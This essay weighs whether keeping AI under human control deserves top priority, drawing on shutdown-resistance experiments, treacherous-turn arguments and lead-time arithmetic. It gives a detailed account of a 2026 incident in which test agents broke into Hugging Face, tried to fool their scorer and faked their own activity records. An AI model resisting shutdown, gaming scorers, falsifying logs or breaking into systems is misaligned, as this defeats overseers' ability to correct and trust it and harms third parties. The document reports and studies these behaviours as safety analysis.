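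The mathematical version of this argument is based on counting options. Suppose an agent must choose one of four states to stay in for ever, and one of them is being switched off. If every order of preference is equally likely, being switched off ranks first in only a quarter of cases. With 1,000 states, it ranks first in one case in 1,000. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2021. If action A leaves open all the options that action B does, or equivalent ones, then at least as many rearrangements of the agent's rewards favour A as favour B.

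Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to predict a catastrophe. An agent may find power useful without pursuing it, or may pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe works only if AI systems care so little about such things that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

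He also doubts that counting options tells us much about real systems. An agent acts on the rewards it has, even if most rearrangements of those rewards would lead it elsewhere. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge set of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there, which would give developers an easy way to make AI safe. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, then the number of states is also a poor guide to how an agent will treat being switched off.

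This is a convincing argument against using the theorem as a forecast. Even *The Veto Variable*, which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes that the idea establishes an incentive but not its strength. But the case for putting control first only requires that AI systems *may* seek power in pursuit of unintended goals, and a one-in-five chance would be more than enough. Experiments and incidents matter more than theorems for that weaker claim.

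Experiments on whether models resist shutdown have had mixed results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether once it was clear how to comply.

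Thorstad infers that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, which is a fair and reassuring reading of these results. But the task was trivial and the models date from 2025, so the study is weak evidence either way about far more capable systems with more at stake.

He also points out that language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every human tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused for the right reasons. This understanding makes a system less likely to crudely misunderstand a goal. It is much weaker evidence of what the system will do, because, as MIRI argues, an AI system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without sharing their values. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong.

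Christiano thinks the break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. In lectures republished by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he says the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that these two further steps are likely. The incident is good evidence that trained agents will take resources without permission, but it doesn't show whether more capable agents would go much further.

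Training against unwanted behaviour may not remove it. Ngo and colleagues warned in 2022 that if people punish the power-seeking they notice, a system could learn to seek power discreetly. Christiano reports that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. This is the main reason to take unintended goals seriously even in systems that behave well in tests.

### Whether a loss would be permanent

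*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a loss of control could become permanent. A misaligned system might pretend to be aligned during training because it expects to gain power later. By the time anyone found out, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

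Agar expects people to have many second chances. He thinks the first autonomous AI systems will be "clumsy", knowing a lot about the world but acting badly in it. If one formed the goal of giving people cancer, its operators would notice when it started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. They could then rewrite its code, which parents cannot do with a badly behaved teenager.

So far he has been right, since people have regained control after every known incident. But his argument assumes that AI systems become capable gradually. In an intelligence explosion, they could go from clumsy to formidable within one or two generations, which would leave little time to correct mistakes. People could probably still recover from some losses of control, and estimates of the danger should count those separately from the permanent ones.

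### Whether other problems depend on control

If people permanently lost control of AI, they could no longer decide how to share the wealth it creates, what rights to give digital minds or how to use new medicines. They would keep only what the AI systems allowed them. This is the best reason to give control priority over other concerns.

Success on other problems depends on many things besides controlling AI, such as avoiding a nuclear war or a permanent world dictatorship. Control also depends on progress on other problems. Rivalry between countries can push them to take shortcuts on safety, so diplomats who reduce that rivalry also help to keep AI under control. And some good work does not depend on control at all. A malaria vaccine protects a child this year whatever happens to AI later. Control is necessary for most long-term plans, but that alone does not make it more important than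 the other things those plans require.

### Whether early work helps

Christiano wrote in his September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that AI companies can reduce the risk a good deal on their own by strengthening their safety measures, publishing evidence about the risks and agreeing on common standards. He did not think the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable.

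Paul Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he puts the plan's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. The work could still be worthwhile, because a project with a 10% chance of removing half of a risk removes 5% of it on average.

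Safety work can also backfire. Christiano helped introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It was meant to make AI follow human preferences, and it helped. But according to Hinton, it also made the public release of chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Estimates of how much a piece of preparation would help should also consider whether it might speed up AI development.

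### An expected-value example

Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 10% chance of happening, people have a 20% chance of permanently losing control if it does, and preparation would remove 5% of that risk. Preparation would then lower the overall chance of losing control this way from 2% to 1.9%, a reduction of 1 in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001

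Preparation would lower the chance of a permanent loss of control by 0.1 percentage points, from 2% to 1.9%. If a permanent loss killed everyone, preparation would save an expected 8 million of the world's 8 billion people. It would most probably make no difference, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would save everyone.

Saving 8 million lives in expectation would justify a lot of effort. If the preparation cost $100 billion, that would be $12,500 per life. But the result depends heavily on the three percentages. If each were ten times smaller, the preparation would save 8,000 lives in expectation at $12.5 million each, which is not clearly worth the money. The example also assumes that a permanent loss of control would kill everyone, while Christiano says only that most people could die.

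This arithmetic supports giving control serious attention, but not ranking it above other concerns, because it includes no figures for them. Suppose an explosion also brought a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship, and preparation could remove 10% of that risk. With the same 10% chance of an explosion, preparation would lower the overall risk of dictatorship by 0.1 percentage points, the same figure as for control. The estimate for a danger that does not depend on an explosion, such as an ordinary pandemic, would not be discounted by the chance of an explosion.

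### What researchers think the risk is

Christiano's estimates are much higher than the 2% in the example. In his September statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In the November lectures, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems make the decisions that matter on Earth and people are as unable to stop them as an ordinary citizen would be to stop the US military.

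He thought the chance would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped for much better odds, but still expected the risk to be "exceptionally high" with realistic policies. He stressed that there is no model for calculating the probability and no similar past event, so any number is "someone's subjective opinion".

People often quote the 50% estimate without its condition, which is that nobody slows down to be careful. The 15% estimate takes into account what companies and governments will probably do. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, without any slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This third number is an estimate of what AI could do, and a system with that ability might never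 use it.

Other estimates vary widely. Hinton has called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control future AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

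These are opinions, and many of the people who hold them have read one another's arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Still, the survey makes it hard to dismiss the risk as a fringe worry. Using Christiano's 15% instead of the 2% raises the expected number of lives in the example from 8 million to 60 million.

### Should improbable disasters govern policy?

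Agar thinks control should not come before other concerns. He disagrees with Bostrom, who wanted to delay human-level AI until someone had solved the control problem. Agar argues that Bostrom showed only that people could do little to stop a superintelligence if it formed the goal of wiping them out, not that AI progress is likely to produce one with that goal.

Agar compares control to other unsolved technical problems. In 2016 no battery could power a car for 600 kilometres, but people had good reason to expect one because batteries were steadily improving. There is no similar reason to expect a time machine that could bring back a live tyrannosaur, because no existing technology is progressing towards one. Agar thinks control is like the battery problem. He expects AI progress itself to produce the solution, in which case slowing AI down would also delay the solution.

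He grants that some risk would remain but thinks the benefits justify it. He compares this to jogging, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that morning but can still be sensible. He argues that a "very improbable" disaster should not hold up AI that could help with cancer, climate change and poverty.

The comparison with batteries is imperfect because a failed battery does not stop anyone from building another. The comparison with jogging is also imperfect because joggers choose the risk for themselves, while an AI company takes it on behalf of everyone. Yoshua Bengio drew the opposite conclusion in an interview with Wiblin, saying that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him. That is too strict as a general rule, because refusing every such risk could mean giving up very large benefits. But it makes sense to demand more safety when the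 harm is permanent and most of the people exposed to it have had no say.

Agar gives no figure for "very improbable", and his reasons for that judgment are out of date. His example of a clumsy system was Watson, an IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not have planned a trip to Christchurch, which an AI agent can now do. He opposes delaying AI, but he accepts "reasonable steps" to reduce the risk, which would include much of what people mean by preparation.

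A more general worry is that a large enough possible benefit can make any gamble look worthwhile. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a trillion trillion future lives is worth a trillion lives in expectation, over 100 times the number of people alive today. If governments set policy this way, anyone could take control of the world's budget by making up a large enough disaster. Most people rightly distrust this reasoning, though it is hard to say exactly where it goes wrong.

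The worry does apply to arguments that combine a minute probability with the vast number of people who might live in the future, but the case for control does not have to rely on such an argument. The example above counts only people alive today and uses a 2% risk, which no government would ignore in a nuclear power station. One researcher's work can also be worthwhile despite its tiny effect on the outcome, just as safety inspections are worthwhile even though each inspector has a tiny effect on the number of plane crashes.

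### Other challenges that an explosion would raise

The best-known rival view comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also expect an intelligence explosion and think AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think preparing for it involves more than alignment, and they reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, in which humanity either fails to align AI and loses everything, or succeeds and then has AI solve all its other problems.

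"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" calls the most consequential developments "grand challenges". They include AI takeover, destructive technologies, concentration of power, the lock-in of particular values, digital minds, the ownership of resources in space and damage to people's ability to tell what is true. The paper argues that aligned AI could later help with some of these, but that others will arrive too early or need agreements that people can reach only beforehand.

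New weapons would be dangerous even if every AI system did as it was told. Engineered pathogens could spread faster than natural ones and kill a larger share of the people they infect. A large aircraft hangar could hold roughly one beetle-sized explosive or poisonous drone for every person on Earth. A country that expected a rival to develop a perfect missile defence might attack before it lost the ability to retaliate.

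Digital minds raise a different problem, because nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious and companies have reasons to mislead people in both directions. Companies can sell more AI companions if the companions seem to have feelings, and they can use AI workers more freely if the workers deny having any. If AI systems could vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would win elections. Digital minds also affect control, since giving AI systems some freedoms might reduce their incentive to deceive people and seize power, but might also make a takeover easier.

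MacAskill and Moorhouse define a grand challenge as one where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the gap between immediate extinction and a near-perfect civilisation. This bar is low enough that a challenge that could make a 0.1% difference and one that could make a 20% difference would both be on their list. The list is therefore good evidence that control has serious rivals, but it does not rank the challenges. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI takeover gets much less attention than it should. Forethought's summary of their paper warns against being a "single-issue voter" on AI, but accepts that people can concentrate on one challenge without ignoring the rest.

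### Seizure of power by people

Of these other concerns, the seizure of power is the most similar to a loss of control. Dictators today need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, a ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation. The head of a government, an AI company or an army could use such systems to stage a coup. The new regime could then use surveillance to identify dissenters, and keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of a model it knew to be loyal. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could keep a regime and its values in place for an extremely long time.

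The case for worrying that people will use AI to seize power is in one respect stronger than the case for worrying about AI takeover, because it does not depend on instrumental convergence or on any theory of what AI systems want. There is plenty of historical evidence that some people will seize power when they can. Better alignment would not help by itself, because a would-be dictator needs AI systems that reliably obey their owner.

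A dictatorship would probably leave most people alive, and its leaders would still have some human concerns. How much this matters depends on how bad a person thinks permanent tyranny is compared with extinction, which evidence about AI cannot settle. A ruler would also have to keep control of the AI systems, and could lose it after a coup.

Some measures would help with both dangers. Good security makes it harder for an AI system to escape and for a person to steal it. Records of who gives AI systems important instructions would help outsiders notice a rogue employee as well as a rogue system. But a government that put all advanced AI in a single, tightly guarded project might reduce the risk of losing control while making a coup easier.

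### What "priority" means

People who call control the top priority may mean that it is the most important problem, that it should be addressed before other problems, or that it should get the most resources. The five premises support these claims to different degrees.

The claim about importance is plausible but unproven. If superintelligence may pursue unintended goals, and a loss of control would be permanent, few problems are as serious. An AI-enabled dictatorship might be as serious, since it could also be permanent and may be at least as likely. Someone who finds Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking convincing could reasonably put the risk of dictatorship first.

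The stronger argument for putting control first is about timing. A way to keep AI systems under control would be useless if people found it after the systems had escaped, whereas people who kept control could still change their minds about taxes or space law. But this argument doesn't put control ahead of other problems that can't wait. Rules about who may command a powerful AI system, for example, would also have to exist before somebody misused one.

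The claim about resources depends on how much good the next person or dollar would do, which the premises do not establish. Suppose control is twice as important as preventing AI-enabled coups, but 1,000 people already work on control and only ten on coups. If the value of an additional person is inversely proportional to the number already working on a problem, the next person would do 50 times as much good by working on coups. The real numbers may be very different, and both problems could well deserve many more people than they have.

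## Could preparation wait until an explosion had begun?

Some preparation could wait. A company that already has the authority and the technical means to stop a training run can do so within hours, so it doesn't have to decide years ahead whether to stop one. But laws, inspection regimes and safety research take years, and an intelligence explosion might leave only months between a clear warning and the point where people can no longer change the outcome. This is the strongest argument against waiting. Waiting is also risky because people might not survive the mistakes they needed to learn from, they might lose the ability to step in as AI took over the research, and the AI systems might resist correction or behave well only while they were weak.

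### Mistakes that people could not learn from

People usually make a technology safer by trial and error. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) called this approach "unworkable" for disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its potential, because nobody would get to apply the lesson. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, there was some concern that the explosion might set the atmosphere alight. The physicists had to rely on calculation because running the test was not a safe way to find out.

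This is close to true by definition. It is unclear how many AI failures would be of that kind, and so far none has been. Many other dangerous technologies have also turned out to be manageable after the fact. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews 40 years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rules usually came late and then caught up. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started to reduce their emissions. But the article counts this as a success only because the environment could withstand the delay.

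Nuclear power and aviation are better comparisons for AI, because a rare failure in either can be disastrous. Engineers built in several layers of protection without waiting for the worst accident, and operators track small failures closely. The article argues that this worked remarkably well. It puts the projected deaths from the Three Mile Island accident at zero. Chernobyl had a dangerous design and reckless operators, and the article puts its projected deaths at about 35 soon afterwards and 4,000 from later cancers. The world survived even that accident and learned from it.

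Bostrom's argument therefore rules out waiting for the worst failure, but not learning from smaller ones. How much people can learn from smaller failures depends on whether they come first, and whether they are similar enough to the worst one for the lessons to help prevent it.

### Losing the chance and the skill to step in

Chan and colleagues warn that as AI systems take over AI research, people could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems. They would probably lose the opportunities first. An engineer who writes code and launches experiments notices odd behaviour while doing so. Once AI systems do all of this work, people see only what someone has arranged to show them.

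Expertise would fade more slowly, since people don't forget how a training run works within a year, but it would go out of date. If the field moved at ten times today's pace, a researcher who took a two-week holiday would miss the equivalent of nearly five months of progress today. AI systems would have made most of the changes, and people might need other AI systems to explain them. According to Chan and colleagues, reliable oversight of AI by AI is still unsolved, and recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

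People have not lost this ability yet. AI systems still get stuck and need help, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Companies could also keep people involved, for instance by requiring someone to understand and approve every major change. That would slow them down, so a company in a close race would be tempted to drop the requirement just when it mattered most. This is a good reason to agree on such rules while people still follow the research closely. Even late intervention might not fail altogether, because people can cut off a system's computing power without understanding the system.

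### Good behaviour from weak systems

If people wait to prepare until AI systems show clear signs of turning against them, they may be too late. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals, without warning, once it is strong enough. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the Alignment Forum website, explains why the same goals could produce both kinds of behaviour. While an agent is weak, its operators can still shut it down or change its goals, so it does best by trading with others and seeming friendly. Once it is strong, it can resist them and take what it wants.

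An AI could turn against people without a long deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money. Once it is more intelligent, it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests could not have revealed this plan, because the AI had not yet thought of it. Bostrom also imagines an AI that deliberately malfunctions in a way that reassures its engineers. They shut it down, believe they have learned something, and put more trust in a successor with similar goals.

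Today's systems fit this picture only partly. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which an AI patiently waiting for its chance would not have done. But Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity, which is at least a crude attempt at concealment. AI systems that took up deception would probably be bad at it at first, and people would catch some of them, but in an explosion that stage might last only weeks. Catching one system might not be enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a single misaligned AI could corrupt all the systems that come after it, so people would have to check everything it had helped to build.

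The treacherous turn is a problem for early preparation too. Researchers can only test weak systems now, and a good result from a weak system is limited evidence about a strong one. The idea therefore gives little reason to test early rather than late. It does support measures that work whether or not an AI means well, such as limits on its access and a dependable way to shut it down, as long as people install them before the systems are able to interfere.

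### Lead times against the time available

People can leave a measure until they get a warning only if they can then finish it in time. Let L be the measure's lead time, t<sub>W</sub> the date of the warning and t<sub>N</sub> the point of no return. The condition is:

L < t<sub>N</sub> − t<sub>W</sub>

The estimate by Chan and colleagues that progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation gives a way to put numbers on this. Nobody knows where the point of no return would be, so the tenfold point can stand in for it. In the simple growth model, the time it takes for the pace to reach m times its starting level is proportional to 1 − 1/m. If a tenfold rise takes 18 months, the time in months is:

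t = 20 × (1 − 1/m)

The pace has therefore doubled by month 10. An alarm that went off at that moment would leave 8 months.

If r were 1.5, software would become about 125 times more efficient in the months between the alarm and the tenfold point. At today's pace, that gain would take more than two and a half years.

A more sensitive alarm would help somewhat. One set to go off at 1.5 times the starting pace would leave about 11 months, but false alarms would be more likely. Waiting for a threefold rise, to be surer, would leave less than 5 months, and waiting for a fivefold rise would leave 2. Assuming a later point of no return would add little time, because the pace in the model becomes infinite at month 20.

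The example ignores shortages of computing power and data, which would give people more time. It assumes that someone notices the doubling as soon as it happens, and that the pace rises smoothly from today's level. If automation immediately tripled the pace, the alarm would go off on the first day, with less than 5 months left.

Chan and colleagues say that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and history mostly agrees:

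- **A statute.** The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, first appeared as a proposal in 2021, and negotiations continued into 2024, according to the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025).
- **A regulator.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, three months after the president signed the law that created it. It could start so quickly because it took over staff and rules from an existing agency.
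- **A verification regime.** Countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, after more than a decade of negotiation. It took effect, with its inspections, in April 1997.
- **A safety research programme.** Christiano and his colleagues published their work on training AI with human feedback in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which relied on the method, more than five years later.

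The 8 months in the example are four-ninths of the 18, and this fraction stays the same however long the tenfold rise takes. So a measure started when the pace doubles will be ready in time only if the tenfold rise takes at least 2.25 times as long as the measure does.

| Measure | Lead time in the example | Tenfold rise must take at least |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | about 3 years | 7 years |
| Regulator, with law and staff in place | 3 months | 7 months |
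| Verification regime, after signing | over 4 years | 10 years |
| Safety research programme | over 5 years | 12 years |

Even a somewhat slower takeoff would leave too little time for the three slow measures. If the acceleration in the example were half as strong, everything would take twice as long, so the time between a doubling and a tenfold increase would grow from 8 months to 16. If improved systems could join the research only once every three months, that time would be about 12 months.

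One case of each kind is a small sample, and governments can move much faster in an emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. AI could also shorten some lead times, though it would probably speed up research more than negotiations between rival countries. A company can install new monitoring without waiting for legislation or a treaty.

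The example of the nuclear regulator suggests that people can get round the problem by doing the slow part of a measure in advance. L in the inequality then covers only the quick part left for later. A government could pass a law now that gives an agency the power to limit AI research, and could hire and train the agency's staff. The agency would use the power only if the evidence justified it.

### Too early to know, too late to change

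Even if late preparation is risky, preparing for everything at once is difficult, for a reason that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in 1980. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review how later writers have used this idea, now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

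One argument for waiting is that we may know too little about superintelligence to write good rules for it. The first draft of the EU's AI Act focused on specific uses of AI, and lawmakers had to add rules for powerful general-purpose models after these suddenly appeared, according to the ASU Future of Being Human initiative. Rules written today for the design of superintelligence could prove far less suitable than that first draft. But the case also shows an advantage of starting early, since lawmakers could amend a bill that was already under negotiation.

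One argument for acting soon is that AI could become entrenched. As a technology spreads, companies and their customers come to depend on it and resist limits. If hospitals, banks and armies relied on AI, even a government with the legal power to switch it off might hesitate to do so.

Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that people can easily correct. Genus and Stirling stress that he also wanted to keep several technical options open, so that society would not depend on any one of them. For example, he preferred many small units to a few very large ones. By this standard, the best early preparations for controlling AI are those that make it easier to change course later. Good information about what companies are doing would help, as would a way for hospitals to keep working without their AI systems.

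The dilemma is a tendency, and regulators have often overcome it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that they did best when a new technology carried a familiar kind of risk. For example, even a revolutionary factory emits chemicals that scientists already understand. Regulators did worse when the cause of the harm was new or the technology was a broad, loosely defined capability, and both are true of AI.

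On the other hand, a few technically competent organisations develop the most advanced AI, and the article attributes part of nuclear power's safety to a similar concentration. But nuclear operators learn from years of experience with stable designs, while AI designs would change every few months in an explosion.

### When waiting has a value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when one of the options is irreversible and people can expect to learn more. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

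Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain the concept in *Quasi-Option Value* with a two-period model, which can be applied to AI using invented numbers. Suppose a society can hand AI research over to AI systems this year or next, and can never take it back. Going ahead this year brings an extra benefit of 1. After that, there is a 90% chance of a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 50.

- **Go ahead now:** 1 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 5
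- **Wait, learn which outcome to expect, and go ahead only if it is good:** 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is better, even though going ahead at once would be worthwhile on average. Someone who forgot the chance to learn would value waiting at only 4 (9 − 5) and would go ahead. The quasi-option value is the 5 points they overlooked.

In this example, the chance of the bad outcome times its size is 5, so waiting is right as long as the extra benefit of starting now is less than 5. If the extra benefit were 6, the society should go ahead despite the risk. Arrow and Fisher did not claim that irreversible actions are always wrong.

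This is an argument for delaying the explosion, which is different from preparing for it early. Applied to preparation, the theory can favor either acting early or waiting. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, such as when money is spent on equipment with only one use. For example, a government that spent billions of dollars on inspection equipment for one type of chip might regret not waiting a year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) compares quasi-option value with work by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on the value of waiting before an irreversible investment.

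A decision not to prepare becomes irreversible once less time remains than the preparations would take. A wasted budget is usually a much smaller loss than a permanent loss of control. So there is a good case for starting early on slow measures that can be adapted later, and for waiting to buy specialised equipment that can be obtained quickly.

The value of waiting also depends on whether people learn anything while they wait. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that requires development from learning that doesn't. A company probably has to drill some wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of native plants without anyone developing the land. If people can learn what they need to know only through development, the case for some development is stronger. AI safety involves both kinds of learning. Researchers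 can improve monitoring with the systems they have, but some faults may appear only in more capable ones.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that learns in both ways and does not bear all the harm it might cause. They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company can scale up the technology in each period and adjusting this "speed limit" as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds whatever extra information the company has. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also supports gradual adoption. In its model, if the harms are large and grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when progress is faster.

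These models support neither rushing nor waiting indefinitely. But they are theoretical, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can enforce a cap from the first period. A government that had not yet created the regulator could not enforce the cap in the early periods.

### If progress is slow and continuous

AI may improve slowly, with each system only slightly more capable than the last. The first dangerous systems would then do limited harm, people would correct them, and most of the corrections would still work on the next generation. Cars became cleaner in roughly this way, and Agar expected people to have similar chances to correct mistakes with AI.

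Slow, continuous progress would largely answer Bostrom's objection to trial and error, because many errors would be survivable. It would help less against the treacherous turn, which Bostrom illustrates with a story of gradual progress. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires on civilians, engineers respond by building smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. They are right about those accidents, which came from poor judgement, but they have learned little about an AI with good judgement and the wrong goals.

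Slow progress would not preserve people's ability to step in either. They would have more time to notice that they were losing touch with the research, but their skills would also have longer to fade.

The lead-time argument holds only if progress is slow enough, and continuous progress can still be fast. The growth curve in the example has no jumps, yet it leaves only 8 months after the alarm. Progress might not even look continuous to outsiders, because at ten times today's pace, a company that released a model every three months would put two and a half years' worth of progress into each one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from AI systems of intermediate power.

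The tenfold rise would have to take about seven years to leave time after the alarm for a statute that takes three years. The simple model gives half that time even for an r of 1.2, the lowest of the central estimates, though a shortage of computing power could stretch the rise to seven years or prevent an explosion altogether. Someone confident of such a slow pace can reasonably leave most legislation until the warnings are clearer, but anyone who considers a fast explosion plausible has to start the slow measures before knowing whether it will happen.

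## Would anyone see it coming in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will ever make everyone agree that advanced AI is close and that it is time to act. Events in 2026 mostly support him. People inside a leading AI company would probably notice an intelligence explosion starting, but governments and the public might not hear of it for months, and even then people would disagree about what the evidence meant. Governments could shorten the delay by deciding in advance what companies must measure and who sees the results.

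### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, bases his argument on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. Nobody wanted to look panicky, so everyone tried to look calm and took the others' calm as reassurance.

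A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but people respond to it much more readily. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so anyone can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expects plenty of evidence that general AI is approaching, but no shared signal that lets people act on it without embarrassment. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could reasonably conclude that chess was easier than they had thought, rather than that machines were close to general intelligence.

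Yudkowsky also thinks experts will be little help. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Anyone who knew less than the leading team would have found these advances even harder to predict. Yudkowsky selected these examples, and some famous predictions about AI were too early, such as Good's guess of 1978. But the examples show that a technology can seem remote to its own inventors shortly before it arrives.

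One part of his prediction has already failed. He expected that people would be embarrassed to say human-level AI was near until almost the end, and that even then they would say only that it might be 10 or 15 years away. Leading companies now say openly that they expect to automate AI research by 2028. The other part, that the evidence would always be open to argument, got a good test in July 2026.

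### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they needed. The test was called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent was given a program with a known weakness and had to use it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual safeguards and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often started looking for a way to cheat.

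Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The roughly 1,200 agents on the makeshift message board sent one another over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments to help the group, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks.

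Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face wanted to learn enough about the automatic scorer to fool it. Stealing answers was not the main aim, since within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden data for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

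The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the records they examined, all in small tests. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but a person investigating them would have read the same records.

### Who noticed, and when

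People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, during training, and late that month an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal system. Security staff rebuilt the system, which erased the messages. But the people in charge did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and testing resumed. The agents had another board running by July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11.

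Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose AI was responsible, and announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff connected the alert to the attack the next day. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time.

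This closely resembles the room filling with smoke. People inside the company had the information for about six weeks before the attack, but they could not stop the tests, and no rule specified what observation should end the tests.

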